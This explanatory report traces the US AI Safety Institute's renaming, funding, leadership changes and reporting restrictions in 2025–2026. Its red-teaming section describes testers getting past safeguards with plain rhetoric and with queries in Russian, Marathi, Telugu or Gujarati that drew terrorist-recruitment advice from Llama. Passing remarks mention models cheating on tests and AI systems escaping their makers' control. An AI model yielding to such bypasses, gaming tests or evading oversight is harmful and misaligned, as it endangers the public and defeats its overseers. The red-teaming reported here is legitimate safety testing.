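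## The AI Safety Institute under Trump, 2025 and 2026

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, but a month later job cuts seemed likely to end it. On 19 February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, about one in seven of its staff. The cuts would target employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal agencies. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this meant most of the institute's staff, because it was little more than a year old. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST had no permanent director either.

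Meyer thought the institute was "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense. But Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted the world to follow American standards. The administration ultimately kept the institute but changed its purpose.

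### Wired on the research agreement

Wired reported an early sign of that change in March 2025. NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside partners. These partners form a consortium that NIST announced in November 2023 and that grew to about 280 organizations. Its members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, nonprofits, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

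Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), says members are expected to contribute expertise, data, models, products or facilities and to work with NIST on shared projects. The agreement is not a regulation, and companies outside the consortium have no duties under it. Its wording matters mainly because it shows what the government wants help with.

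*AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) described Wired's finding that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The Australian trade magazine B&T, also describing Wired's findings, added that the new agreement dropped work on tools for tracking misinformation and deepfakes and asked one working group for testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

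The 2023 notice supports Wired's account of what came before the changes. It lists all three deleted terms among 17 fields of expertise, and its tasks include developing tools for "authenticating digital content", which would cover labels on synthetic images and video.

Some of the reaction went further than the evidence. B&T wrote that NIST had instructed scientists to "avoid considering" the three subjects, but NIST had removed them from a list of skills without banning their use. A researcher at the institute, speaking anonymously, told Wired to expect AI to be "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly". The research agreement is weak evidence for such a broad prediction, since most companies' legal duties stayed the same. The change did show that NIST had stopped asking its partners to look for certain problems.

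Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that bias is something researchers measure. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Compared with its answers to standard American and British English, its answers to the other varieties showed 9 percent less comprehension, 25 percent more demeaning content and 19 percent more stereotyping. In a second study, on image generators, 16 percent of pictures of financial analysts included women, who hold 43.9 percent of those jobs in the United States.

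Researchers of any political view could repeat these tests, but they would still have to decide what counts as fair. Science can't settle, for instance, whether pictures of a profession should match its actual workforce or show equal numbers of men and women. That dispute is no reason to stop measuring bias, and the "woke AI" order itself depends on somebody knowing how to test for it. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, noted that NIST had long guarded its apolitical reputation, though tensions between science and politics were not new there.

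It is hard to tell whether the new wording changed any research. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST has published no records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. The group also seems to have been fairly inactive. In July 2026, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said its activities would "resume in earnest" the following month.

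By then NIST had dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and set up six task groups. One of them is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. So two of the subjects from the 2025 dispute came back, but to help intelligence analysts rather than the general public. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

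Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in the consortium. The amendment limits what they may say publicly about the consortium to one prescribed statement, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who say more. Members who plan an op-ed must send NIST the draft for clearance. This restriction is more concrete than any in the accounts of the 2025 agreement.

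### The unpublished red-teaming report

In August 2025 Wired reported that NIST had never released a study of weaknesses that testers had found in several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. The organisers later explained in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) that the exercise followed an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI, held that round with NIST, and 457 people enrolled.

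In the qualifying tasks, participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant invent facts and a television guide reveal spoilers. NIST chose these tasks as safe substitutes for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that reveals spoilers against instructions fails in much the same way as one that reveals private data.

The organisers picked the Arlington testers from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. One tester, who has a humanities PhD, wrote in *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College blog, that ordinary language could often get around the safeguards and that some "rhetorical expertise" helped.

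The teams attacked products from four companies, looking for failures in six categories of risk from AI 600-1, a NIST guide to generative AI. They also had to judge whether the guide was useful for this kind of testing.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes Wired's account of the results. About 40 researchers (a figure that may include people besides the invited testers) found 139 new ways around the safeguards in two days. They tested Meta's Llama language model, the AI platform Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. When testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, Llama explained how to join terrorist groups. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks.

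The figure of 139 shows that the safeguards were easy to get around, but not how often they failed, because the published accounts don't give the number of attempts. It also combines results from four very different products, so it can't be used to rank them. The most useful finding for NIST may have been that some of the risk categories in its own guide were reportedly too vague to use in practice. Other companies were relying on the same guide.

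Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that hostility to diversity topics was the reason, and another theory was that the government's interest had moved to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

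A second post by the Williams blogger, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers wrote a report that was never published. The blogger places this in January 2025 and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". Biden was president until January 20, so if Wired's sources are right, officials may have withheld the report in anticipation of Trump, without any order from the new administration. Such self-censorship would be harder to prove than a direct order because it may leave no document behind.

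The organisers' own paper also omits details about the Arlington event. Kennedy and colleagues thank NIST staff and name NIST as their partner for the qualifying round, but attribute the Arlington event to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". They promise to discuss its "scientifically significant results" in their presentation, but the paper gives no count of failures.

NIST released its study of the related pilot program in November 2025, ten months into Trump's term, which is some evidence against a general ban on such reports. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organizations, tested on the same meal, travel and television tasks. In one set of ratings, the annotators judged that a system had broken its rules in 49 cases and kept them in 218 (NIST, 2025).

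That report was much safer to publish. Its sample results refer only to "Application A" and "Application B", and revealing television spoilers would do little harm to a company's reputation. The Arlington report described ways of getting terrorist recruitment advice out of a well-known company's model. Commercial sensitivity could explain part of the difference, although Wired's sources gave a political reason and no official has offered another.

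### CAISI and the turn after Mythos

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name dropped "safety", but the testing continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. CAISI's research blog also covered ways models cheat on tests.

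The center's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Burns had come from Anthropic, which probably counted against him. The administration had labeled the company a national security threat after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over at the end of the month.

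By then another Anthropic product, the Mythos model, had changed the administration's view of testing. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems. In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's AI Action Plan.

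CAISI, which many people had written off in February 2025, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, whose organization Humane Intelligence had run the Arlington exercise, called the administration's new interest in oversight a complete reversal. But she told Goldman she feared evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

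Testing under the agreements also has a technical limit, because a tester who can question a model but not examine its training may miss risks hidden inside it, and the companies decide how much to show. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit on machine learning security, said his group had identified 23 such risks in frontier models and that only the developers can manage them.

### Voluntary review and the halt to publication

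Kevin Hassett, the head of Trump's National Economic Council, said in May that companies might have to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The executive order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. It asks companies to voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Unlike a drug company, which needs approval to sell a new medicine, an AI company can decline this review and release its model anyway.

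The order also directs several departments to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies, power companies, hospitals and others can find and fix software flaws. The order offers the government access to the AI models themselves, which is more useful than the reports Biden required, but companies can refuse.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

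There is a case for some secrecy. Officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and a detailed account of a model's abilities might help an attacker choose which model to use. This would justify leaving methods and particular flaws out of published reports, but it is a weaker reason to withhold every report, including those that would only tell buyers whether a model had improved.

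Officials were also competing for control. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some people in the administration thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The companies had reason to want a capable testing office, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI just before the halt.

CBS News reported that the White House had finalized its testing framework for the voluntary reviews in August but had not released that either as of 10 September. Without the framework, outsiders could not tell what companies had agreed to submit or what would count as a bad result.

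Fall left before it was finished. He resigned after about three months in the job, and his resignation was confirmed on 20 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

### CAISSI and the White House

A Trump executive order told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The change gave the institute its third name, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts". In most AI research, the term means a system far more capable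 than any human, but the new usage also covers ordinary software.

Officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters of the new arrangement think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and Congress had already provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, said in 2026 that the center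 lacked "appropriate funding".

The supporters also have a point about attention. CAISI was a small office inside NIST and had little protection when officials closer to Trump took an interest in its work in June. A powerful sponsor might have helped it keep its role, and its tests matter only if someone with authority acts on them.

So far, though, the critics have more evidence. The center was never as independent as a court, because it belongs to a department whose secretary works for the president. What independence it had depended on custom and on publishing its results, and the administration had stopped publishing them five months before the reporting arrangement became known. No one has shown that officials altered a finding, but people outside the government cannot check while the evaluations remain secret. The hoped-for budget increase had also not arrived by early November.

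Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In September, after accounts of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By the time of the ABC News story, the administration had not said how it would check the companies' compliance.
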